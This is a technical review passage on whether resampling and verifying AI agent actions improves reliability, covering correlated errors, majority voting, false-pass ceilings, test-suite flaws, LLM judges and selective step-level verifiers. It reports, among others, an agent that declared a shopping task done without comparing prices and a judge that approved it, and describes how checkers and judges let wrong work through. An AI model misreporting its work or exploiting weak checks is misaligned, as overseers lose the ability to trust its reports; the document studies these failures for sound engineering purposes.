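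Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the formula for independent draws overstates how many problems repeated sampling will solve whenever success rates differ between problems. They also found values of ρ between 0.41 and 0.61 in the 2024 logs. By the formula above, one perfectly flagged redraw would correct about 55% of Llama-3-70B's errors on school mathematics, but only 14% of Llama-3-8B's errors on competition problems. These models are far behind current ones, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest.

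Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) report a much larger correlation in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. On their main set of 529 questions, errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from two different models. On two other sets, the correlations within a model were 0.89 and 0.73.

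Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced its error by a median of only 1.7%. If the errors had been unbiased and independent on each question, the error would have fallen by 74 to 79%. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 more than quadrupled the typical spread of the answers but changed the error of the average by about 1% at most, because the answers were still scattered around the same wrong value.

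The study used small models with extended reasoning switched off, and most of their answers were wrong by more than a factor of three, so stronger agents may behave differently. Its correlation describes the size of numerical errors, so it can't be used directly in the formula for c, which concerns actions that are either right or wrong.

Mistakes also recur in choices between a few options. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had language models predict how individual people would vote. Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for over 99% of voters. Errors for the worst-represented group were statistically the same with five runs as with one.

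### Do agents repeat their failures?

The studies above mostly concern single answers, but an agent takes many steps, and small differences early in a run can change the result. Researchers measure how often this happens by giving an agent the same task several times. The table combines results from Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026), and two benchmark studies, *ORAgentBench* (2026) and *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026).

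| Agent and tasks | Runs per task | Always solved | Sometimes solved | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, software bugs (Shen and colleagues) | 8 | 51% | 30% | 19% |
| GPT-5, desktop tasks (Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues) | 10 | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, operations research (*ORAgentBench*) | 3 | 13% | 31% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet, 87 mixed-difficulty tasks (*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*) | 5 | 14% | 14% | 72% |

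The rows are not directly comparable, because more runs give a task more chances to end up in the "sometimes" column. Still, another attempt could help every agent on a substantial share of tasks. But on the software bugs, about 58% of failed runs came from the 28 tasks that the agent never solved in eight attempts. More than half of the tasks in the "sometimes" column were also close to one extreme, with either one success or seven.

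Current frontier models also score differently when they repeat a task. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) asks agents to reconstruct electronic circuits by experimenting with their pins. When the agents received no description of the circuit's function, GPT-6 Astra's scores in two trials of the same task differed by 15 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 16, though there were only 18 tasks.

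*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models released over two years, with five runs per task. It scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. This is 1 if the agent always or never succeeds and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Consistency was low for all the models and had improved little. Low consistency is bad for reliability, but it means a larger possible gain from trying again, since (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p).

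It is unclear whether better agents leave less for a redraw to fix. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), agents had to find the causes of faults in computer systems. Switching from a weaker to a stronger model cut the share of cases solved in some but not all of three passes from 32–36% to 7–8%, while the share solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 points. But Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Part of this difference may come from their measure, which counts a model as fully consistent on a task it always fails.

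These figures concern whole runs, while a checker usually flags one action. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) looked at the tool calls themselves. On a scale from 0 to 1, agents scored 0.87 for choosing the same tools in the same order and 0.69 for filling in the same arguments. The mistake in the roaming call is in an argument, so a redraw has some chance of changing it. But variation in the arguments was not significantly related to success, which suggests that many of the differences were harmless rewordings.

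When a mistake recurs, the system has to change something about the situation. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote vague instructions to state what counted as success. This raised the share of tasks that GPT-5 solved in all three runs from 45% to 58%. With the original instructions and up to five retries after failures, the share reached 56%. For Kimi 2.5, retries raised the share from 36% to 50%, while the rewritten instructions raised it only to 38%. The rewriting drew on the benchmark's scoring scripts, and an operator would rarely have anything that precise. Showing the model its failed call also changes the situation, but in *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) this made small models more likely to repeat the call.

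### Voting when there is no checker

If nothing can judge an action directly, the system can draw several and execute the most common one, a method called majority voting or self-consistency. It became popular after Wang and colleagues showed in 2023 that it could raise accuracy on school mathematics by 17.9 points. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes this gain to errors that differed from one attempt to the next.

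Voting removes occasional mistakes but makes recurring ones more likely. In the example with easy and hard steps, if each step has only one possible wrong action, a vote over three draws almost never fails on an easy step but raises the error rate on hard steps from 80% to 90%. Overall, 9.1% of actions are wrong, compared with 9.8% for a single draw. The figure is 9.4% with five draws and 9.8% with nine, and it approaches 10% with more. With a perfect checker and five draws, 3.3% of actions would be wrong.

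Voting works better when the wrong draws differ from each other, because the right action can then win with much less than half of the votes. Bay and Yearick examined 256 attempts by a very small Llama model at each of 500 competition problems. The right answer appeared at least once for 88% of the problems and was the most common answer for 45%, but it had a majority for only 20%. In a choice between two phone lines, all the wrong draws are for the same line, so the right line needs more than half of the votes to win.

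More recent experiments found little benefit from voting. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of legal documents, voting over three identical requests changed the accuracy of four models by between −0.40 and +0.41 points. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tried to make the voters' errors less alike by giving each voter a different strategy for competition mathematics. No prompt change moved the score by more than about 2 points, whereas replacing a smaller model with a larger one raised it by 8 points.

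A system can also execute an action only when several draws match. This works for stray mistakes but can miss those the model repeats. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector based on disagreement on factual questions. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples. When the model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 samples, the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, about the same as guessing or worse, because the detector counted agreement as a sign that the answer was right.

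Tan and colleagues also compared nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly. If agents follow the same pattern, checking whether samples agree will catch a smaller share of their mistakes as they improve. For example, an agent that reads "primary" as the customer's own phone would pass such a check with five matching tool calls, all for her son's line.

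## How good must the tests or the verifier be?

Most calculations in the previous section assumed a perfect checker, so any action that passed was right. Real checkers accept some wrong actions, and each extra draw is another chance for one to pass.

### Accepting one candidate or ranking several

In the simplest loop, the system draws candidates one at a time, checks each one and stops as soon as one passes. If none passes within the allowed number of draws, the system returns nothing and can ask a person instead. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) distinguishes this from ranking, often called best-of-N, where the system draws several candidates and returns the one with the highest score. Ranking always returns something, even when every candidate is wrong.

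The loop needs a checker that rarely accepts a wrong candidate, while ranking needs one that scores a correct candidate above every wrong one in the same sample. Ranking correctly gets harder as the number of wrong candidates grows.

### What each kind of checker can miss

Proof checkers come closest to being perfect verifiers. A proof checker tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from the rules of logic, so a proof that passes proves the formal statement. The checker may run out of time on a correct proof, but then the system can sample another. The formal statement may not express what the user meant, however, and very few of the tasks that agents do come with a formal statement.

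Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones, so they miss mistakes that appear only on other inputs. Stroebl and colleagues give the example of a function that should return the positive numbers in a list. One model's version also cut off the decimals, turning 2.5 into 2, and it passed because the tests contained only whole numbers. Other programs passed the tests but failed on an empty list or were too slow for large inputs.

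Execution feedback is what the environment returns when an action runs, such as an error message or a query result. It catches crashes and malformed calls, but a database query that joins the wrong tables still returns rows, just as the wrong roaming call returned a success message.

A reward model is trained to score answers, usually on human ratings or on examples of right and wrong answers. It can learn to reward features that often accompany good answers but don't make them good, such as length or a confident tone. A language model can also act as a judge by reading the task and the candidate and writing a verdict. This works for almost any task, but the judge may misread the account record just as the agent did.

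### The ceiling from false passes

Suppose each draw is right with probability q, right answers always pass, and wrong answers pass with probability a. A draw then passes with probability q + (1 − q)·a, of which q comes from right answers. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

q/(q + (1 − q)·a).

With a = 10%, a passing answer has a 94% chance of being right if the model is right 60% of the time, and a 71% chance if the model is right 20% of the time. The formula doesn't include the number of draws because, in this simple case, every draw has the same odds. An answer that passes on the tenth draw is therefore as likely to be right as one that passes on the first.

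More draws only make it more likely that something passes. Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that the chance of returning a right answer after N draws is this ceiling multiplied by the chance that at least one draw passes. For the model that is right 20% of the time, one draw returns a right answer in 20% of cases, a wrong one in 8% and nothing in the rest. Ten draws return a right answer in 69% of cases and a wrong one in 28%.

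Rearranging the formula shows how good the checker must be. The table gives the largest share of wrong answers the checker can accept if 95% or 99% of all the answers it accepts must be right.

| Draws that are right | For 95% right after checking | For 99% right after checking |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 47% | 9% |
| 60% | 8% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 1.3% | 0.25% |

A checker can be mediocre if the model is usually right, but it must be nearly perfect if the model is usually wrong. Confirming that a checker is nearly perfect is hard. If it rejects all of 300 known wrong answers, it could still let through as many as 1% of wrong answers in general. Ruling out a rate above 0.25% would require it to reject all of about 1,200 wrong answers.

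### Later draws come from harder tasks

The formula uses the same q for every task. In practice, the tasks left after a few draws are mostly hard ones, as in the earlier example with easy and hard steps. On hard tasks, a larger share of the draws that pass are wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues model this with two kinds of task, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of programming problems. Llama is right 87% of the time on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of the incorrect ones. The figures in the table are calculated from these values.

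| Draw | Hard tasks among those left | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 84% |
| 2 | 83% | 58% |
| 3 | 97% | 42% |
| 4 | over 99% | 38% |

With unlimited draws, 72% of the accepted answers are right. Applying the simple formula to the model's average success rate of 56% would give 84%.

The table also shows when to stop drawing answers. If a wrong answer does C times as much harm as a right answer does good, another draw is worthwhile only if more than C/(1 + C) of the answers it would add are right. When harm and benefit are equal, the threshold is 50% and the system should stop after two draws. When a wrong answer is four times as harmful, the threshold is 80% and it should stop after one. When a wrong answer is ten times as harmful, the threshold is 91%, so the system should not use this model for these tasks, even if computing costs nothing.

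### What better tests revealed

Stroebl and colleagues described this limit early and clearly, when repeated sampling looked like a way for weak models to catch up with strong ones. They used two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP, which have extended versions with many more tests, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. They treated the original tests as the checker and the extended tests as the ground truth, so a false pass was a program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones.

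They drew at least 200 programs per problem on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+, from models ranging from small open ones to GPT-4o. They then calculated how often a program that passed the original tests was correct, which is the accuracy a model would reach with unlimited draws. This limit was lower for weaker models, and for several of them it was below the accuracy of a single answer from GPT-4o, so they could never catch up by drawing more. An operator with only the original tests would not have noticed the gap, because the weak models' programs passed.

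The researchers also took into account the harm from each false pass. When a wrong program was four times as harmful as a right one was useful, the best number of draws was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison. With more draws, the share of false passes rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama models, so more draws were worthwhile for the Code Llama models when mistakes did little harm. The researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference.

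Most of the effect came from problems with poor tests, so adding tests to those problems would probably help more than adding them everywhere. Iyengar found a similar pattern after running 80,403 programs written for CodeContests, a set of competition problems. The public tests accepted no wrong programs on most problems but accepted many on a few.

### Stronger models make subtler mistakes

The share of wrong programs that tests accept varies with the model that wrote them, so an operator can't measure it once and keep the figure. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval and found that wrong programs from better models pass more often. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o.

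Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but the two works measure different rates. Iyengar measured the share of wrong answers that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing answers that are wrong, which falls as models improve. Both findings can be true. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, about 3% of its passing programs are wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and only 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, about 12% of its passing programs are wrong.

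Weak models probably make blatant mistakes that almost any test catches, while the mistakes of strong models appear only on unusual inputs. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) supports the claim about weak models. Wrong programs from two small Qwen models tended to fail many of the tests, so random subsets of the tests let through similar shares of them. A short test suite tuned on a model like that could miss a larger share of the mistakes after an upgrade to a stronger model.

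Reward models show the same effect, but it is easier to correct. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more wrong answers from Llama 3.1 70B than from the smaller 8B version. When Iyengar reset the pass mark for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted more wrong answers from the 70B model. A test suite has no pass mark to adjust, so the operator has to write better tests.

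These comparisons stop at GPT-4o, which is far behind current models. If the trend has continued, today's agents make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of their mistakes pass a given set of tests.

### When the same model writes the tests

People wrote the tests in these experiments, and Stroebl and colleagues left open what would happen with tests written by language models. According to *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025), such tests miss a much larger share of the bugs in programs written by people than in programs written by models. This matters for agents that edit existing software, where many of the bugs were written by people.

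A worse problem arises when the model that writes the program misunderstands the task and then writes tests based on the same misunderstanding. In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) caused such misunderstandings on purpose by adding one false sentence to the description of a programming problem. They had a model write 64 programs and picked the one that did best on tests written by a model that had read the same sentence. In one problem, the false sentence was that the input lists were sorted. The chosen program relied on this, and the tests included no unsorted list that would have exposed the mistake. One of the 63 rejected programs handled lists in any order correctly.

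With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on HumanEval+, the false sentences lowered the share of correct final programs from 86% to 72%. At least one of the 64 programs was correct for 84% of the problems, so the selection step missed an available correct program for 12% of them. It missed fewer when the researchers removed the false sentence from the test-writing prompt but kept the same programs, so the tests were part of the cause.

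More tests of the same kind barely helped. For the 7B model, they raised the share of correct programs from 77.0% to 78.0%, and sampling more programs lowered it slightly. A separate check for robustness, which did not rely on the false sentence, raised it to 81.8%, or 82.4% with more compute. The models are small and the false sentences artificial, but an agent can easily introduce a false assumption of its own. If it takes "primary" to mean the customer's own phone, a test it writes for the roaming call will probably confirm the wrong line.

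### Tests that reject right answers

A checker can also be too strict. If right answers pass with probability t, the share of accepted answers that are right becomes

q·t/(q·t + (1 − q)·a).

Stroebl and colleagues consider false rejections less serious than false passes because the system can draw again. This is true if wrong answers never pass. Otherwise, each time a right answer is rejected, the next draw may be a wrong answer that passes. With q = 20% and a = 10%, the ceiling is 71% if every right answer passes, 56% if half of them do, and 20% if only a tenth do. In the last case, right and wrong answers pass equally often, so the check does not improve accuracy.

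Tests can be very strict. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 bugs and feature requests from open-source Python projects, and AI companies used it for years to compare coding agents. An agent sees the description and the code but not the tests, which come from the project's own fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them.

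In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details missing from the description. The tests for one problem import a function called "get_annotation", so a working fix fails if it gives the function another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features beyond those described. The description of one problem covered a single fix to a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three separate issues.

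OpenAI picked problems that a good model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. Still, it amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or at least 16% of the 500, in a set that experts had already screened for these faults. Stroebl and colleagues thought it unclear whether a checker ever rejects every correct answer to a task in practice, but the tests for some of these problems come close to doing so.

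With such tests, an answer may finally pass because of luck or memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems the company considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model recalled a parameter from the project's release notes that the tests required but the problem description left out. A company's private test suite is less likely to have leaked into a model's training data, but it can easily require a particular function name.

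False rejections do the most harm when the agent has only one attempt. Iyengar studied a language model that judged patches for SWE-bench Verified problems. With one attempt, discarding patches below a pass mark of 0.5 lowered the share of solved problems from 32.5% to 25.1%. A lenient pass mark was best with two attempts, and a stricter one was best with four or more.

### Picking the highest score among many

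Ranking with a reward model can get worse as the number of candidates grows. Each score reflects both the answer's quality and the reward model's error. The more answers the system compares, the more likely it is to pick one because the reward model overrated it.

Suppose 20% of a model's answers are right, and a reward model scores them above nearly all the wrong ones. But one answer in 1,000 is wrong and gets the highest score of all. If the reward model picks the best of 25 answers, its pick is right 97% of the time, because the 25 almost always include a right answer and rarely include a high-scoring wrong one. With 100 answers, the pick is right 90% of the time, and with 1,000 only 37%, because a larger sample is more likely to include a high-scoring wrong answer. Researchers call this decline over-optimisation. Stroebl and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Leo Gao and others, which showed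 that optimising against a reward model can lower true performance.

Iyengar proves that, in general, the accuracy of picking the highest-scoring candidate approaches the share of right answers at the very top of the score range as the number of candidates grows. That share can be higher or lower than the maximum accuracy of accepting any candidate above a pass mark. Iyengar tested a score that combines many weak checkers. On 500 competition mathematics problems, picking the highest score was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for language-model judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it was right about 43% of the time, which was worse than using one judge.

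*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes a theoretical result by Huang and colleagues that ranking more candidate answers may not help when a model rarely produces good ones. The same result suggests that a variant that accepts or rejects candidates would partly remedy this.

Ranking works well when there are few candidates and the score is accurate. In *Review, Refine, Repeat*, Chakraborty, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Flash turn rough sketches into web pages and kept the page whose layout best matched the target. The layout score rose from 17.9 for one attempt to 21.5 for the best of two and 25.8 for the best of six. The checker compared each page with the right answer, which an operator can rarely do. The gains shrank when the researchers added noise to the checker's scores.

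### Judges that approve too easily

A language model that judges an agent's work usually reads the trajectory, often including the agent's explanation of what it did. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on more than 1,200 trajectories from web and desktop tasks. On the web tasks, most judges approved 82% to 90% of the successful runs but rejected only about half of the failed ones. In one run, the user asked for the cheapest opaque phone case. The agent searched, added a case to the cart without comparing prices and declared the task done. The judge wrote that the agent had fully accomplished the task and praised it for finding the cheapest case.

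The researchers call this agreement bias, a tendency to favor whatever information is in the model's context. The bias also appeared when a very different model had produced the run, and the judges saw screenshots as well as the agent's actions, so a preference for the judge's own writing can't fully explain it. The judges also seemed to know what a good run should look like. When the researchers asked about the task without showing the run, the judge listed sorting by price as a normal step.

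The researchers therefore had the judge list the requirements for success before it saw the trajectory, and then compare the trajectory with the list. The table shows the effect on web tasks. The last column applies the ceiling formula to an agent that succeeds 43% of the time, the average in these runs, and assumes that all tasks are equally hard.

| Judge | Successful runs approved | Failed runs caught | Ceiling |
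|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 50% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1, criteria first | 80% | 65% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 with long reasoning | 84% | 65% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 with long reasoning, criteria first | 73% | 83% | 76% |

Writing the criteria first also made the judges reject more good runs. Part of that increase is harmless, because the benchmark's scripts counted some lucky runs as successes, such as when the first case in the list happened to be the cheapest. In live use on web tasks, the agent's success rate stayed at 46% when a judge gave it feedback without writing criteria first, and rose to 50% when the judge wrote them first. For the roaming call, the criterion would be that the line code belongs to the number the customer gave, and the judge should write this down before reading the agent's message that roaming is now active.

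Asking more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar tested eight language-model judges on wrong answers to competition mathematics problems, and a third of those answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 51% to 53% and the share of right answers accepted from 93% to 96%, which barely changed the final results. On GPQA, where the judges disagreed more about wrong answers, using nine verdicts raised the share of right final answers by 1.2 percentage points with 4 candidate answers and by 4.8 points with 64.

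## Which steps are worth checking and redrawing?

A coding agent may take about fifty actions to fix one bug, and most of them are routine, such as listing a directory or opening a file. Checking every action takes a lot of compute, and each check risks replacing a good action with a worse one. It is better to check only the steps where redrawing the action could change the outcome, but the system has to find those steps without knowing how the run will end.

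### What each design costs

The system can let the agent finish several runs and keep the one a judge prefers. Three runs take three times as much compute as one, plus the compute for judging them. The system can also draw several candidate actions at every step and execute the best. A selective system scores the agent's first proposal at each step and draws alternatives only when that score is low.

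The cost of checking single steps depends on how providers charge. An agent rereads its whole history before each action, so much of its cost is for input (text the model reads) rather than output (text it writes). Providers charge less for input that the model has just read, because they keep it in a cache. Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, turn this into a formula. If x and y are the input and output costs of an unchecked run, α is the cached price as a fraction of the normal one, and the system draws n candidates at a share c of the steps, the agent's model costs

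x·(1 + α·c·(n − 1)) + y·(1 + c·(n − 1)).

Using the same model to judge the candidates adds c·(x + β·y), where β is the cost of writing the judgements relative to y. If checking shortens runs, the total falls in proportion.

Suppose input makes up 80% of the cost of an unchecked run, cached input is 80% cheaper, and β is 2. Drawing three candidates at every step then costs 1.72 times as much as an unchecked run, and judging them raises this to 2.92 times. Doing this at only 5% of steps costs 1.04 times as much without the judge and 1.10 times with it. Checking every step would pay for itself only if it made runs 66% shorter, or 42% shorter if the judge were free. The largest reduction in run length in the main experiments was 19%.

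### A small verifier with two jobs

Zou and colleagues trained a verifier from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The verifier first scores the agent's proposed action from 0 to 1. If the score meets a threshold, such as 0.2, the system executes the action. Otherwise, the agent's model draws alternatives, the verifier scores all three candidates, and the system executes the one with the highest score.

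To build the training data, the researchers collected 500 successful runs by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on practice bugs. At each step they had weaker and stronger models propose five actions, and they discarded near-duplicates. They executed the remaining actions from the same state and recorded the results. GPT-5.6 read the actions and results, wrote criteria for a good next step and scored each action. The researchers trained the verifier on 30,000 of these scored actions from 6,000 steps. In use, the verifier scores an action before the agent runs it, so it has to predict the result, which GPT-5.6 could read. The best version writes a checklist for the proposed action in one call and scores the action against it in another.

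The scores it learned from may not always be sound. In one example that the researchers present as a success, a function misidentified Mercurial repositories as Git ones. Two candidate actions rewrote the function, but both rewrites had faults. The model with a checklist chose to run the two failing examples from the bug report. This was harmless, but the agent had already run them a few steps earlier. Another candidate would have tested malformed addresses, which the agent had not yet done.

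The table shows results on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, whose tests sometimes reject correct fixes. The figures after ± are the spread between repeated runs, and costs are multiples of an unchecked run's cost.

| Design | MiniMax-M2.7, solved | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 75.47% ± 1.40 | 1.00 | 72.60% ± 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Three runs, agent's model chooses | 75.85% ± 0.87 | 3.50 | 74.30% ± 0.58 | 4.19 |
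| Three runs, perfect choice | 82.20% | 3.00 | 80.60% | 3.00 |
| Every step, agent's model chooses | 75.27% ± 1.86 | 3.35 | 72.67% ± 0.90 | 3.99 |
| Every step, Qwen3.5-4B chooses | 76.40% ± 0.69 | 2.26 | 72.53% ± 0.70 | 2.03 |
| Selected steps, untrained verifier | 76.93% ± 1.21 | 1.20 | 73.60% ± 0.35 | 1.17 |
| Selected steps, trained verifier | 77.20% ± 0.87 | 1.09 | 74.27% ± 1.01 | 1.13 |

With the trained verifier, the system drew alternatives at only 3.4% of MiniMax's steps, or between one and two steps per task. When MiniMax itself checked every step, the system cost three times as much and solved slightly fewer tasks than with no checking.

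If a perfect judge chose among three finished runs of each task, MiniMax would solve about 34 more tasks than with a single run. This shows how often MiniMax can solve a task it has just failed, but no operator has a perfect judge. When MiniMax chose among its own three runs, it gained only about two tasks.

### How large is the gain?

With selective checking, MiniMax solved about nine more of the 500 tasks, while the spread between unchecked runs was about seven tasks. If each average comes from three runs, as the baseline does, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in six. For DeepSeek, the probability is about one in twelve. Similar gains with two agents are more convincing than a gain with one, but a few more runs could easily change the estimate.

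The DeepSeek result is also the cleaner test because the researchers used a threshold of 0.2 without tuning it. They chose the MiniMax thresholds on 202 of the tasks whose outcomes varied most, and then included those tasks in the final score.

The cost figures exclude the verifier because it runs on local hardware. But it scores every proposed action, and the best version makes two calls per action, so a run of 46 steps needs more than 90 calls. These are cheap compared with calls to a large model, but an operator who has to rent the hardware will pay more than the extra 9%.

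Training mostly reduced how often the small model drew alternatives. The untrained model raised MiniMax's score to 76.93% but drew alternatives at 12.6% of steps. A version trained to give only a score reached the same 76.93% while drawing alternatives at 0.45% of steps, or roughly once every five tasks. It drew them about 106 times in total and solved seven extra tasks. The best version drew them almost 800 times and solved only one or two more tasks than that. If these gains are real, nearly all of them came from replacing a small number of very bad proposals.

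The score-only version helped the agent when it intervened rarely but made it worse when it chose at every step. The agent solved 68.5% of the 202 tasks alone, 72.3% when the verifier intervened at 0.47% of steps, and 67.2% when the verifier chose at every step. Zou and colleagues suggest that the verifier had learned to compare very different actions from several models, while three draws from one agent often differ only in small ways. Such a verifier might recognise a terrible action but be unable to rank three reasonable ones.

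An operator could therefore use the small model as the gate and a stronger model as the selector. With MiniMax as selector, the trained gate reached 73.3% on the 202 tasks at 1.29 times the cost, compared with 72.0% at 1.24 times when the small verifier did both jobs. This 1.3-point gain is smaller than the spread between runs, which was 2.6 to 3.8 points, so the idea is only promising so far.

The clearest loss came from telling the agent about the verifier. When the researchers asked MiniMax to propose varied alternatives for a verifier to choose from, it solved only about 70% of the 500 tasks. The agent changed how it moved from exploring the code to fixing it, and its runs became shorter but worse. The system should probably draw alternatives without telling the agent.

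### When an untrained verifier is not enough

The untrained verifier's success on coding tasks doesn't carry over to every setting. *Think Twice, Act Once* (Singhi, Bialas and colleagues, 2026) tested a method called VeGAS on simulated household robots, which follow instructions such as putting a sports object on a table. At every step, the agent proposed 16 actions, a verifier judged each one five times, and the robot performed the action with the most approvals. Both the agent and verifier used Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that can read images.

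Before training, the verifier did not raise the agent's success rate. The agent succeeded 64% of the time with the verifier and 65% without it on one benchmark, and 44% either way on another. After training, the verifier raised success to 71% and 49%, respectively. The untrained verifier chose from the same kind of candidate set, so the improvement came from better choices and not simply from drawing more actions.

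Records of household tasks usually contain only successful runs, so the researchers had OpenAI's o3 rewrite them with realistic mistakes, such as fetching the wrong object, putting it in the wrong place or trying to pick up something the robot had not yet found. o3 also explained whether each action was right. The trained verifier helped even a much larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, whose score rose from 30% to 38%.

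The verifier did almost as well without the camera image, reading only the agent's description of the scene. This suggests it mostly checked whether the action followed from the description, so it would probably miss errors in the description itself.

Drawing ten candidates instead of two raised the chance that at least one was right from 68% to 89%, as judged by o3. If the draws had failed independently, the chance with ten would have been above 99%. Each step with 16 candidates took 96 model calls, though running them in parallel kept the delay to 8 seconds, compared with 3 for a single action. Selective checking might avoid most of those calls, but Singhi and colleagues didn't test it.

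### Using disagreement to find difficult steps

A system without a trained gate can measure how much the agent's own draws differ. Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, tried this on web tasks with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Drawing more actions at every step and taking the most common one soon stopped helping. On one benchmark, success rose from 38.8% with one draw to 43.2% with ten, but was 43.0% with twenty, and twenty draws used about 19 times as many tokens as one. On another benchmark with longer tasks, success fell from 22.6% to 15.1% with twenty draws, perhaps because equivalent actions with different wording split the vote.

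The researchers then had the model act as an "arbiter", reading the candidates and choosing one. With five candidates, this raised the success rate on the longer tasks from 20.2% to 27.4%. But the arbiter sometimes rejected a correct action that appeared in nearly all the candidates.

Their method, CATTS, therefore calls the arbiter only when the draws disagree enough. One measure of disagreement is the difference between the vote shares of the two most common actions. If nine of ten draws are clicks on the same button and one is a click on another, the difference is 80 points and the system follows the majority. If the votes split 4–3–3, the difference is 10 points and the arbiter decides. CATTS improved on majority voting by up to 11.8% and used fewer tokens than drawing and judging more actions at every step.

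It still has to draw several actions at each step to measure disagreement, so it uses much more compute than a gate that scores one proposal. Like other methods based on disagreement, it also misses mistakes that recur across the sampled actions.

### When to stop trusting a run

A gate like the one in SWE-Verifier judges one action at a time. If it wrongly flags 1% of good actions, it will raise at least one false alarm in about 37% of successful 46-step runs, assuming independent errors. That may be acceptable if a flagged action is only redrawn, but not if the alarm ends the run.

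*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to combine the scores of successive steps while limiting false alarms over the whole run. Suppose a checker marks each step good or bad, and 20% of the marks are bad in runs that will succeed, compared with 60% in runs that will fail. The system starts with M = 1. A bad mark is three times as likely in a failing run, so the system multiplies M by 3 for each one. A good mark is half as likely in a failing run (40% compared with 80%), so the system multiplies M by 0.5.

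If the marks are bad, bad, good and bad, M becomes 3, 9, 4.5 and then 13.5. An operator who accepts false alarms in at most 10% of successful runs sets the limit at 1/0.10 = 10, so the system stops this run after the fourth step. Stopping at the first bad mark would instead end 89% of successful ten-step runs.

The limit works because M stays at 1 on average in successful runs, where the average multiplier is 0.2·3 + 0.8·0.5 = 1. Since M is also never negative, Ville's inequality implies that it reaches 10 in at most one successful run in ten, however long the runs are and however often the system checks M.

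Real scores take many values and depend on one another, so the researchers estimate M from past runs with a simple statistical model. This estimate is imperfect, so they set the limit using the highest value of M in each of a separate set of successful runs. With their settings, this set must contain at least 49 runs to keep false alarms to 10%, and about 765 to keep them to 1%. The guarantee applies only to runs like those in the sample, so the operator should collect new ones after changing the agent or its tasks.

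Well-calibrated scores alone don't give this control. Suppose 99,000 runs score 0.5% and 1,000 score 50%, and exactly those shares succeed. Stopping only the runs that score below 1% would still end 495 of the 995 successful runs.

The researchers tested E-valuator with three agents on mathematics and question answering. On HotpotQA with a 40% limit, it stopped 31% of successful runs and 78% of failing ones. Stopping whenever the checker's raw estimate of success fell below 40% caught 84% of failing runs but also stopped 60% of successful ones. The underlying checkers were weak, with an average AUROC between 0.59 and 0.70, and no statistical method can add information that their scores lack.

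Stopping a run also does not, by itself, repair the agent's mistakes. On a set of mathematics problems, E-valuator saved 16% of the tokens but lowered accuracy from 57% to 49%. It would be more useful for triggering another attempt, which Sadhuka and colleagues suggest but did not test. The operator would still have to measure the effect of the new attempt, since even an accurate critic can make an agent perform worse by interrupting it.

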